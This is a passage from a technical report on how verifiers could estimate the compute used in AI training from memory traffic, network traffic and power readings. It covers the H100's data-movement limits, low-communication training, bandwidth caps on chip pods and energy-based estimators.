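Even for large matrices, the actual intensity depends on the software. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to compute dram__bytes_read.sum & dram__bytes_read.sum*, a user reported multiplying a 32,768 × 2,048 matrix by a 2,048 × 32,768 one, which takes 4.4 trillion operations. The profiler recorded 2.43 GB of reads and 2.14 GB of writes, so the intensity was about 960 operations per byte. The writes match the size of the result in a 16-bit format, but the reads were about nine times the size of the two inputs, so the chip fetched much of the data repeatedly. Without repeated reads, the intensity would have been about 1,800.

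### The highest intensity of a matrix multiplication

A chip has to fetch data repeatedly when the matrices it is multiplying are too large for its on-chip storage. The size of that storage therefore limits how much arithmetic the chip can do per byte moved, whatever software it runs. Hong and Kung proved the first such limit in 1981. They showed that multiplying two n × n matrices requires moving at least a constant times n³ ÷ √M numbers, where M is how many numbers the storage can hold.

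A verifier needs the value of the constant, because a larger constant means that a given amount of traffic permits fewer operations. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (2022) reports that Irony, Toledo and Tiskin obtained about 0.35, Dongarra and colleagues raised it to about 1.84, and Smith and colleagues reached 2 and showed that it cannot go higher. The upper bound on operations is 5.7 times as high with 0.35 as with 2.

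*A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (Smith, Lowery and colleagues, 2017) starts from a geometric fact that limits how many multiply-adds a chip can perform with a given set of numbers. Each multiply-add is represented by a small cube in a three-dimensional grid. The cube's shadows on three walls represent the numbers the operation uses, which are one from each input matrix and one partial sum in the output matrix. A solid whose shadows have areas *a*, *b* and *c* has a volume of at most √(*abc*), so with *a* numbers from one input, *b* from the other and *c* partial sums, a chip can perform at most √(*abc*) different multiply-adds.

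Now divide the computation into stretches during which the chip reads 2M numbers. It starts each stretch with at most M numbers in storage, so it has at most 3M to work with. The product abc is largest when the three shares are equal, at M each, which allows √(M³) = M√M multiply-adds. Dividing by the 2M numbers read gives √M ÷ 2 multiply-adds, or √M operations, for each one. If Q is the count of numbers read and written during the whole multiplication, the exact result is

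operations ≤ √M × (Q + 3M)

The 3M term allows for numbers already on the chip at the start or left there at the end. For a large multiplication, this term is small compared with Q, so the limit is close to Q√M.

A chip can come very close to this limit by keeping a √M-by-√M block of the output in storage and reading √M numbers from each input at each step. It multiplies every number from one input by every number from the other, so 2√M reads supply M multiply-adds.

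### The limit for an H100

This example applies the limit to an H100 using the chip's specifications. Nobody has tested the calculation as a verification method. NVIDIA (2022) lists 132 processing blocks, each with 256 KB of combined cache and shared memory, plus a 50 MB cache that all the blocks share. Each block also has 256 KB of registers, which hold the numbers in immediate use. The total is 33.8 + 33.8 + 50 = 117.6 MB.

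That is room for 58.8 million 16-bit numbers, so √M is about 7,700. Each number moved allows up to 7,700 operations, or about 3,830 per byte. At that ratio, memory traffic of 258 GB/s, which is 7.7% of the memory bandwidth, would allow the chip's peak of 989 TFLOP/s. With heavier traffic, the limit is above the chip's peak rate and doesn't tighten the capacity limit from chip-hours.

The result depends only weakly on the storage figure. Leaving out the registers would raise the threshold from 7.7% to 9.1% of bandwidth, but an upper bound has to include all the storage the operator could use. The number format matters more. The chip can hold twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers, and each takes half as many bytes to move, so the limit rises to about 10,800 operations per byte. The threshold falls to 5.4% of bandwidth, even though the 8-bit peak is twice as high.

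The table converts two levels of traffic on one H100 into operation rates, in TFLOP/s, at different intensities.

| Type of work (16-bit) | Operations per byte | Rate at 100 GB/s | Rate at 1 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text for one request | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Generating text for 64 requests together | Up to 64 | Up to 6.4 | Up to 64 |
| The matrix multiplication from the forum | 960 | 96 | 960 |
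| Highest possible for large matrix multiplications | 3,830 | 383 | 989 (the chip's peak) |

When memory traffic is 1 TB/s, or 30% of the chip's bandwidth, the chip could be doing almost no arithmetic or running at its peak. At 100 GB/s, however, the limit rules out arithmetic rates above 39% of the peak.

For the training run of Llama 3.1 405B, memory traffic would have been useful only if it was light. The run's capacity limit was slightly above California's threshold. A verifier could have placed the run below the threshold from traffic alone only if traffic averaged less than about 235 GB/s per chip, or 7% of bandwidth. At the intensity of the forum example, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reports would have produced about 360 GB/s per chip. Larger matrices might have needed less traffic, but training also includes steps such as normalization, which Kundu and colleagues note do little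 arithmetic for the data they move.

### Work that escapes the limit

The limit holds for large matrix multiplications done in the ordinary way, with no result calculated twice. If the matrices fit on the chip, the limit allows a lot of arithmetic with no memory traffic. On an H100, the 3M term alone allows 1.35 trillion operations per multiplication, while multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices takes only 17 billion. A program can repeat such a small multiplication for months without accessing main memory. A verifier who sees only the total traffic does not know how many multiplications there were, so they cannot tell how many times to add the 3M term.

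NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the manual for its data-centre monitoring software, describes a program designed to load the matrix units of an A100. The program ran at about 253 TFLOP/s, 81% of the chip's 16-bit peak, while the reading for memory activity stayed at 0.000. If the software rounds to three decimals, the program performed more than 300,000 operations per byte of memory traffic, about a hundred times the limit for large matrices on that chip.

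A test program like this does no useful work, and the parameters of a large model do not fit in one chip's on-chip storage. They might fit across many chips, though. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used have about 1.9 TB of on-chip storage in total, more than twice what the parameters of the 405B model take up. An operator could in principle keep some of the parameters on each chip and pass intermediate results directly between chips. To rule this out, a verifier would have to include in Q all data that reaches a chip over its network links as well as from its memory.

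Attention, the step in which a language model compares each token in a sequence with the others, is a more ordinary exception. It takes two matrix multiplications, and the first produces an N × N matrix, where N is the number of tokens. FlashAttention, a widely used program, does both multiplications in one pass and never writes this matrix to main memory. Its designers showed that its traffic grows at most in proportion to N²d² ÷ M, where d is the number of values that represent each token, often 128. *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (Saha and Ye, 2024) proves that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor if M is at least d². Two separate multiplications have to write the N × N matrix to main memory and read it back, so their traffic grows at least in proportion to N². This is far more than FlashAttention's traffic when M is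 much larger than d².

On a chip with as much storage as an H100, most of the remaining traffic comes from reading the three inputs and writing the output, which together contain 4Nd numbers. The two multiplications take 4N²d operations, so the chip performs about N operations per number moved. This exceeds √M for sequences longer than about 7,700 tokens. Many language models compare each token only with earlier ones, which halves the arithmetic and, other things being equal, doubles that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of 8,000 tokens, so normal practice is close to the exception, and models with longer sequences go well past it.

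Strassen's algorithm multiplies large matrices with fewer total operations by replacing some multiplications with additions. *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2011) derives a separate lower limit on memory traffic for this and similar methods, which grows more slowly with matrix size than the ordinary limit. A developer who used such a method could complete more matrix products with the same traffic than the ordinary limit suggests, although the chip would execute fewer operations for each product.

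The exceptions are a problem because the limit is informative only when traffic is light, and a chip working on data it already holds also produces light traffic. If traffic is 2% of bandwidth, the chip may have done little, or it may have done a lot of arithmetic of a kind the limit does not cover. The verifier needs other evidence about the type of work before relying on the limit.

A verifier who knows the programs in detail can relate traffic to operations much more precisely. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) predicted memory traffic from the way each program divides its matrices into tiles, the blocks that it loads onto the chip one after another. The predictions had correlations of at least 0.99 with counter readings on an A100 for more than 790 matrix multiplications, 380 runs of FlashAttention and 70 of softmax, another common step in language models. Predictions that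 are consistently too high or too low can also correlate this well. But a verifier who knows the programs and the sizes of their matrices can calculate the operations directly, and then use the traffic to check whether the operator described the programs truthfully.

### What the memory counters record

All these conversions start from a number of bytes, which many memory counters do not record. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines the "memory utilization" reading in the company's standard management library as the percentage of time the chip was reading or writing its main memory. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, which documents a tool for managing clusters, describes a similar reading as the percentage of time the memory controller was active. Multiplying such a percentage by the bandwidth gives a maximum for the bytes moved, but the true number could be much lower if the memory was active without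 being fully loaded.

NVIDIA's monitoring software also reports a more precise measure, the fraction of memory clock cycles in which data moved. NVIDIA puts the practical maximum of this fraction at about 0.8. Multiplying the fraction by the peak bandwidth gives a reasonable estimate of bytes per second, so the H100 threshold of 7.7% corresponds to a reading of about 0.08. The software records a value every second by default and can record one every tenth of a second, which is enough for continuous monitoring.

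Some counters do record bytes. The one in the forum example counts each 32-byte block that passes to or from memory, including repeated reads and data that the cache writes back. The data-movement limit covers all traffic, so this is the right count to use. However, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How to measure the number of HBM bytes read/written for a kernel?*, NVIDIA's profiling tools could show bytes only for a particular program or section of code, not while sampling at regular intervals. A verifier who wants several months of records would probably have to use the fraction of cycles instead.

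The operator controls these counters too, and an independent meter is hard to add because the H100's memory is in the same package as its processor. The record may also have innocent gaps, because the monitoring software and NVIDIA's developer tools need the same counters, and NVIDIA advises engineers to pause monitoring while they use those tools. An operator could also pause monitoring to hide work. For any gap, the verifier would have to assume that the chips ran at their peak rate or find another measurement.

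## Estimating operations from network traffic

An independent meter is hard to fit to an H100's memory, but a verifier can count the data leaving a server at the cables and switches it passes through. Cloud companies already count some of this traffic. As with memory traffic, the verifier estimates operations by multiplying bytes by operations per byte, but here the ratio depends on how the operator divided the job among the chips.

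### What the chips send each other

Developers split a large training run in several ways at once, and Kundu and colleagues describe the main ones. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different parts of the training text. Each copy computes its own gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust each parameter, and the copies average them so that they all make the same adjustment. In pipeline parallelism, different groups of chips hold different layers of one copy, and each group passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication and combine their partial results.

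These methods produce very different amounts of traffic. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) gives figures for one training step of Llama 3 70B on 128 GPUs, with four copies of the model. Tensor parallelism moves 35.8 TB, all over the fast links inside servers. Traffic between servers consists of 840 GB for the gradients and 48 GB for the pipeline. A meter on the network switches would therefore miss about 98% of the bytes, and one on the cluster's outside connection would miss nearly all of them, since the copies are all in the same cluster.

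### From gradients to operations

Copies often average their gradients in a ring. Each copy divides its gradients into as many chunks as there are copies and passes chunks to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sums on. After one trip around the ring, each copy holds one finished chunk, and a second trip distributes the finished chunks to all the copies. If the gradients take up K bytes and there are N copies, each copy sends 2K(N − 1) ÷ N bytes. With many copies, that is close to 2K, or two numbers per parameter. The *MonkeyTree* figure fits this formula. Its 70 billion 2-byte gradients take up 140 GB, and each of the four copies sends 1.5 times that, or 210 GB, for a total of 840 GB.

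The arithmetic for one step is about six operations per parameter per token. Dividing it by the bytes sent gives

operations per byte ≈ (6 × parameters × tokens per copy) ÷ (2 × parameters × bytes per number) = 3 × tokens per copy ÷ bytes per number

The ratio of operations to bytes sent does not depend on the number of parameters, because a model twice as large needs twice the arithmetic for each token and has twice as many gradients to send. If each copy of the model processes 32,768 tokens between gradient exchanges and sends gradients as 2-byte numbers, the chips perform about 49,000 operations per byte sent. Doubling the tokens doubles the ratio, because the copies do twice the arithmetic and send the same number of bytes.

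For Llama 3.1 405B, the ratio was probably higher. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), Meta mostly used 128 chips per copy, and each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. Each copy therefore processed 131,072 tokens per step, which gives about 197,000 operations per byte with 2-byte numbers. At the 400 TFLOP/s per chip that Meta reports, a step takes 6.2 seconds. In a ring exchange, each chip would then send about 2 GB/s on average, which is 4% of the capacity of its 400-gigabit connection.

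The formula needs adjusting for some common arrangements. To save memory, developers often divide the parameters among the copies, and each copy collects the parts it lacks just before using them. In the procedure described in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, each step then takes three model-sized transfers instead of two, which lowers the ratio by a third. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters. If it uses a tenth of them and the copies exchange gradients for all of them, the ratio is a tenth of what the formula gives. The verifier also has to know whether the meter adds sent and received bytes together, because such a meter counts every transfer twice.

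### When the number of tokens is unknown

A verifier can calculate an operation count from gradient traffic only if they know how many tokens each copy processed between exchanges, or can at least put an upper limit on that number. The total across all copies, called the batch size, has a soft limit. How To Scale Your Model explains that larger batches bring diminishing returns, because the gradients are already almost free of noise, and that they sometimes make training unstable. It gives DeepSeek-V2's batch size as about 40 million tokens, compared with 16.8 million for the Llama arrangement above.

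A cap on total gradient traffic does not determine the number of copies. If an operator divides the same 16.8 million tokens between two copies instead of 128, the arithmetic stays the same, but gradient traffic falls to 1/127 of its previous level because it is proportional to N − 1, where N is the number of copies.

Pipeline traffic can sometimes supply the missing token count, because it grows with the number of tokens. In the *MonkeyTree* example, each copy has four pipeline stages, so every token crosses three boundaries on the forward pass and three on the backward pass. Llama 3 70B represents each token with 8,192 numbers. At 2 bytes each, the six crossings take 98 KB per token, so 48 GB of traffic from four copies corresponds to about 122,000 tokens per copy. The gradient traffic implies 70 billion parameters. Combining the token and parameter counts gives 2.0 × 10¹⁷ operations for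 the step, without the operator reporting how many tokens it processed. But the calculation requires the width of the model, the number format and the number of stages, so it is most useful for checking a job that the operator has described.

Servers can also do heavy computation with little network traffic. A server with eight GPUs can train a small model or serve a larger one while sending its neighbours only a little text. A low byte count therefore limits how much arithmetic could have gone into a joint training run of a known kind, but not how much the chips did separately.

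### Training that communicates rarely

Researchers have greatly reduced the network traffic needed to train one model across distant data centres. The best-known family of methods is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Copies of the model train separately for many steps before exchanging their accumulated changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) puts the reduction in traffic at a factor of roughly the number of steps between exchanges, and describes a loss of quality from combining the copies as the main drawback.

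That penalty seems modest so far. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Going from one copy to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 copies would need six times as many operations as ordinary training to reach the same performance. Such a run would combine unusually low traffic with unusually high compute, so the ordinary conversion would badly underestimate the compute used.

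*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports larger tests by Google DeepMind. In simulated runs, training across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second (Gb/s), compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary data parallelism. Applying data parallelism's ratio of operations to traffic to the lower figure would underestimate the operations by a factor of about 236. In real training runs, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with the conventional method. Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 Gb/s. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports comparable benchmark results for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

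The number of bytes sent per value can also shrink. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre and found that 5 bits per value were enough for a very small model trained to completion. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated 1 bit per value early in training, the only stage tested. Sending 1 bit instead of 16 multiplies the operations per byte by 16.

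The table compares several kinds of traffic. The last two rows are for Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about 810 billion operations to read one token of text. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits for each token sent.

| Traffic | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Gradients, 32,768 tokens per copy, 2-byte numbers | 49,000 |
| Gradients, 131,072 tokens per copy, 2-byte numbers | 197,000 |
| Exchange every 100 steps of 32,768 tokens, 4-bit numbers | 20 million |
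| Activations crossing one pipeline boundary in training | 37 million |
| Text sent to a model that is serving users | 380 billion |

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest low-communication training runs over the public internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. It expected such runs not to catch up this decade, mainly because small developers would struggle to gather enough chips. A company or government that already owns several large data centres would not have that problem.

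### Which machines share a job

Network traffic is better evidence of which machines worked together than of how much they did. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a cloud platform uses to diagnose slow training jobs without looking at customers' code. The system uses a log of network flows, which records the source, destination, size and time of each transfer. It puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches the switches. It identified 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs from one minute of flows, and the researchers confirmed the result with the customers.

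The system then classifies the traffic between each pair of GPUs as pipeline transfers or gradient exchanges. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are all the same size within a step, while gradient exchanges come in several sizes. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of data was enough to classify every pair correctly. Each step ends with a burst of gradient traffic, so the bursts show where one step ends and the next begins. Jiang and colleagues compared the reconstructed timeline of another 1,024-GPU job with a profiler running on the machines and found an error within 0.3%.

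If the operator declares the model's size and the number of tokens per step, we can convert a count of training steps into operations. For example, a run of 15.6 trillion tokens at 16.8 million per step should produce about 930,000 bursts of gradient traffic, one per step. Many more bursts would suggest that the operator trained for longer than it declared or ran something else. Knowing which machines belong to a job also helps divide a cluster's total among its jobs.

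Jiang and colleagues worked with customers who had no reason to mislead them. A dishonest operator could send meaningless data between unrelated jobs to make them look like one, or pass data between parts of the same job through a storage system. The set of machines running a job can also change for innocent reasons. *MonkeyTree* moves parts of running jobs to other servers to relieve congestion, with about nine seconds of overhead per move. A verifier therefore needs a continuous record rather than an occasional snapshot. Timing is weaker evidence for the newest training methods, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, in which copies of the model don't wait for each other and exchange data in the background while they train.

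Network taps, which copy the data that chips send each other, could resolve some of these ambiguities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using them so that a trusted computer could compare the data with the declared job. From this data, a verifier could learn the number format and perhaps the tokens per exchange instead of assuming them. Operators could add some versions of the taps to existing hardware, but the strongest versions would require redesigned equipment next to the chips. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

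### Traffic in and out of a cluster

Heim and colleagues expect a large training run in a single cluster to exchange little data with systems outside the cluster. Heavy external traffic is therefore a warning sign that the workload may be something else, although backups and data transfers can also cause it.

The amount of traffic limits how often a cluster could have exchanged updates. To help train a 405-billion-parameter model in the usual way, it would have to send and receive 810 GB per exchange at 2 bytes per number. A 1 Gb/s connection can carry 10.8 TB a day in each direction, enough for 13 exchanges, or 53 at 4 bits per number. Ordinary data parallelism requires an exchange every few seconds, so it is impossible over such a link. Epoch AI estimates that using it to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second (Mb/s) would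 take about 5,000 years.

However, a low-communication run might need only a few exchanges a day. The verifier can cap the number of exchanges but not the number of operations between them.

### Limiting external bandwidth

Scher and Thiergart propose restricting network traffic instead of estimating operations from it. Data centres would divide their chips into groups of about 128, called pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. A pod could still serve a model to users, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but pods could not efficiently train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, and watch them by camera, without seeing the operator's code, data or models.

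They illustrate the limit with Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary data-parallel training, a pod has to send and receive gradients at 131 GB/s, assuming that a central server does the averaging. Reading users' text at full speed takes 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less. To allow for better training methods, they assume that exchanges could become 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller, which reduces the required rate to 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, which is just enough for the text and about 100 times too slow for the improved training.

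If the cap worked perfectly, it would also simplify compute accounting, because no training run could exceed one pod's capacity. For 128 H100s at their 16-bit peak, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations a year, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The suggested cap is still far below the bandwidth used in the best published results. The simulated runs that Douillard describes needed 840 times as much, although the comparison is loose because a slower group of chips would exchange updates less often. Pipeline parallelism comes closer to fitting under the cap, because activations are much smaller than a full set of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that pods connected in this way could process about 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if compression improved the rate a hundredfold, compared with 2.6 million for Meta's cluster.

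Practical problems may matter more. At 1 Mb/s, loading the 405B model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But an update as large as the model could be loaded in the same window. Between windows, a pod could complete about 28,000 training steps at Llama's pace, compared with 500 between updates in the original DiLoCo experiments. A run that synchronized so rarely would probably learn inefficiently, but no published test covers this case. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden links, since a radio connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

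The restriction would also affect some honest operators, because images and video take far more bandwidth than text. A government that left the agreement could easily restore the fast connections by changing the network equipment.

Much of the work in some kinds of training could be done within the limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may come to spend most of their training compute on generating data with existing models, which is inference and needs little bandwidth. One example of this shift is INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating practice answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model. The limit would have hindered that project because the generating machines needed regular copies of the updated model, and at 2 bytes per parameter each copy would have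 taken about six days to arrive. It would not hinder an operator who generated training text with a fixed model, since the pods would only have to send out the text.

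## Combining the signals into a best estimate

A cooperative operator can tell the verifier what kind of work the chips ran, allow calibration on the same machines and share readings from inside the chips. The verifier can then aim for an estimate with the smallest error in either direction, rather than a safe maximum. It can combine several signals in one equation, or make a separate estimate from each and average them. Researchers have tested little of this. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, studied power alone and left combinations with other measurements to future work.

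### The energy balance

Moving data uses energy, so a chip that mostly fetches data can draw as much power as one that mostly computes. A verifier who knows how many bytes moved can subtract their energy, along with the overhead, and convert only the remainder into operations:

operations = (measured energy − energy per byte × bytes moved − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

The measured energy is the power reading added up over the whole period. Energy per byte and energy per operation are the amounts that one more byte or operation adds, so neither includes overhead. The terms can be added even when tasks overlap in time. If a chip fetches one block of data while it multiplies another, the overlap hides the time of the shorter task, but the meter records the energy of both, as *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) points out.

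They fitted this equation to NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer used in devices such as drones and field sensors. In *Power Consumption Properties of Modern GPUs*, Holtmann (2024) fitted it to data-centre chips, including the GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU.

| Chip | Energy per operation | Energy per byte | Overhead power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 6.2 pJ | 93 pJ | 98 W |
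| A100, 80 GB | 6.6 pJ | 102 pJ | 107 W |
| GH200 | 4.9 pJ | 97 pJ | 169 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 3.9 pJ | 141 pJ | 17.9 W |

The figures are for 32-bit work. The Jetson runs this work in a shortened format on its matrix units, while the other chips run it on their general-purpose cores.

If an 80 GB A100 draws 300 W while moving 1 TB of data per second, memory traffic accounts for 102 W and overhead for 107 W. The remaining 91 W is enough for about 13.7 trillion operations per second. Ignoring memory traffic would leave 193 W and raise the estimate to 29 trillion, far above the chip's 32-bit peak of 19.5 trillion.

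The size of the memory correction depends on arithmetic intensity. The large matrix multiplication in the forum example performed 960 operations per byte, so at 102 pJ per byte its memory traffic would add about 0.1 pJ to each operation. A chip generating text for a single user performs about one operation per byte, so memory traffic adds about 100 pJ to each operation. The correction is therefore small for most training but very large for some inference.

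Subtraction also magnifies errors. In the 300 W example, a 5% error in the power reading is 15 W, which is 16% of the 91 W left for arithmetic. The method fails for text generation. At 1.6 TB/s and one operation per byte, memory traffic would draw about 163 W and arithmetic only about 3 W, even at 2 pJ per operation. A 5% error in the total would be more than four times the arithmetic power the verifier is trying to estimate. Multiplying the bytes moved by a known number of operations per byte works much better here.

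### Calibrating the equation

To calibrate the equation, an engineer runs programs with known numbers of operations and bytes, measures the energy and time each one takes, and fits the coefficients to the results. Holtmann used four small programs. One started the chip's threads and gave them almost nothing to do, one only copied data, one only did arithmetic, and one mixed arithmetic and copying in an adjustable ratio. The ratio has to vary between runs because, if every program performed the same number of operations per byte, the fit could not separate the energy used by operations from the energy used to move bytes.

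Holtmann's fits explained more than 99% of the variation in energy, but a good fit can still have sizeable errors in its coefficients. For the 40 GB A100, the combined fit gave 6.2 pJ per operation and 93 pJ per byte, while the simpler reference programs gave 7.6 and 78. These values differ by about 20%, although Holtmann describes the two sets as agreeing within 10%. Both sets predict almost the same energy for a job with 12 operations per byte, because the differences cancel. For a job that is nearly all arithmetic, the resulting estimates of the operation count differ by about 20%. The calibration programs should therefore resemble the work the verifier wants to measure.

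They should also run at the same clock speed. AMD's MI210 reached its 300 W power limit during 64-bit arithmetic and slowed its clock, and the fitted equation was then off from the actual energy by a factor of 1.8. Each of the Jetson's roughly 18,000 power settings has its own coefficients, so Prashanthi and colleagues repeated their calibration for 96 of them. Holtmann's coefficients leave out the matrix units and the caches, so they can't be used directly for AI training.

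Overhead needs to be measured locally because it varies between servers. *LLM-PowerTrace* reports idle power of 77.8 W per GPU on one H100 server and 126.3 W on others. Using the lower figure in place of the higher one would raise the estimate of operations by 28% for an H100 drawing 300 W, but by only 8% for one drawing 700 W.

Idle power depends partly on whether a program has opened the chip for computation. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports that opening the chip adds 26 W on an A100 and 67 W on an L40S, even if the program then does nothing. The amount of data the program keeps in memory changes the power by less than 1 W. Engineers should therefore measure idle power after a program has opened the chip, but they don't need to load a model.

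The meter must cover the same components during calibration and use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared two readings on NVIDIA's GB10, which combines a GPU, a CPU and memory in one package. The energy measured for the whole package was typically 1.69 times the energy measured on the GPU's supply line. On separate GPU cards, the usual power reading already includes the memory. A coefficient calibrated on one kind of reading would give badly wrong results with the other.

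On some chips, the verifier may not need a figure for energy per byte. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) describes tests on the H100 and H200 in which NVIDIA's software reported memory power separately from total power. The verifier could subtract that reading from total power instead of calculating the memory term, although the remainder would still include the memory controller's power.

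### A test on a small computer

*flop around and find out llm training workload size* continues its author's 2026 experiment on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with 8 GB of memory. The experiment directly tests the energy balance as a way to estimate training compute.

The estimator used two signals. A sensor on the board measured power on a supply line that the GPU shares with the CPU and a vision accelerator. A hardware monitor reported the percentage of time the memory controller was active. To convert that percentage into bytes, the researcher moved a known amount of data and combined the result with the board's maximum bandwidth of 102 GB/s.

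To calibrate the estimator, the researcher first measured idle power by running a script that did nothing for 90 seconds. The median was 0.642 W, on a board that can draw up to 25 W, and the estimator subtracts that median from every reading. The researcher then fitted three more numbers to training runs with known operation counts: the energy per operation, the energy per byte, and a further overhead for activity that occurs only while a job is running.

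Each test job trained a small language model on random tokens for 900 to 4,800 steps. The researcher varied the model's width, depth and number of attention heads, the length and number of sequences per step, and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters). A standard software tool calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices. The test included the 21 of 26 configurations that kept the GPU active at least 80% of the time.

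The researcher randomly split the 21 jobs into 14 for calibration and 7 for testing, 200 times. The mean absolute error on the test jobs was 4.5%, and the mean signed error was −0.4%, so overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled. But in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one test job was off by more than 10%. Two difficult configurations would be enough to explain this, since a random split puts at least one of any given pair in the test group 57% of the time.

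For comparison, the researcher fitted a version without the memory term to the same splits and plotted its predictions. The written results give an average error only for the full version, so they don't show how much the memory signal helped. There are reasons to expect a modest benefit. If all the jobs perform a similar number of operations per byte, the version without the memory term can account for the energy of memory traffic by fitting a slightly higher energy per operation. The board's memory system also has its own supply line, which the estimator did not use, so the fitted energy per byte probably reflects processor activity that rises with memory traffic, not the energy of the memory itself.

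The test that produced this encouraging average error of 4.5% was easy in several ways. It used one small board, one number format (32-bit) and one session with a single idle measurement. The jobs were synthetic and similar to one another, so each test job closely resembled some of the calibration jobs. All of them kept the GPU busy, so multiplying running time by a typical rate might also have been accurate, but the experiment didn't test this. No job was designed to fool the estimator. The follow-up addresses some of these gaps by using a server with two V100 data-centre GPUs, adding the traffic between them as an input, and testing jobs designed to expose the estimator's weaknesses.

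### Predicting power from a known job

Lee and colleagues built EnergAIzer to apply the same physics in reverse, predicting a job's power draw from a description of the job. It uses the matrix sizes and the usual ways of dividing matrices into tiles to estimate how busy each of six parts of the chip will be, including the main memory, the cache and the matrix units. It then applies the standard formula for a chip's power to each part, with a fitted value for the capacitance, and adds idle power.

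Across seven language and vision models, the average power error was 8.0% on the A100 and 8.2% on the A10, a smaller chip that is also from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. Lee and colleagues also forecast the H100's power without any measurements from that chip, with an average error of 6.7%. The error rose to 12.7% on the L40S, probably because that chip has a different type of memory.

Two experiments show why a verifier needs details about the job. In the first, two matrix multiplications took about the same time, but one drew 54 W and the other 150 W because the 54 W one spread its work unevenly over the chip's processing blocks. In the second, two multiplications used the same program and the same number of tiles, but drew 197 W and 236 W because one reused more data from the cache.

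An 8% error in power leads to a larger percentage error in operations. If an A100 draws 250 W, and 73 W when idle, the error is 20 W, or 11% of the 177 W above idle. Like a predicted byte count, the power prediction is mostly useful for checking the operator's description, but it can also provide an energy per operation for a type of job that the verifier has not calibrated.

EnergAIzer handles only one GPU at a time and does not model communication between GPUs, which large training runs depend on. *LLM-PowerTrace* gives an idea of the error this could cause. Its simpler model, fitted to language models serving users, overestimated power by 4.8–8.7% when several GPUs shared each matrix multiplication.

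### Estimators on data-centre GPUs

The largest test on data-centre hardware used counters instead of power. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe an estimator that NVIDIA uses on its own clusters. It combines the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active with the clock speed:

utilization = share of active cycles × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

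Multiplying the result by the chip's peak gives operations per second, if the verifier knows the number format. The verifier also needs the right maximum clock speed. The H100's matrix units run at up to 1,830 MHz in the common AI formats, while the rest of its processing blocks reach 1,980 MHz. Using the higher figure would make the estimate 8% too low.

In a controlled test of the method, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes on an H100 in a 16-bit format. The estimated utilization differed from the true value by 1.9 percentage points on average. Most of the difference came from padding. The chip works on tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete ones with zeros, so it performs operations that the calculation does not need. Correcting for padding reduced the average difference to 0.06 points.

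The estimate was less accurate for real training jobs. Pedersen and colleagues compared it with the utilization that the training software reported for 608 jobs, each using 8 to 5,888 H100s. The average difference was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the 25% average utilization, and the correlation was only 0.53.

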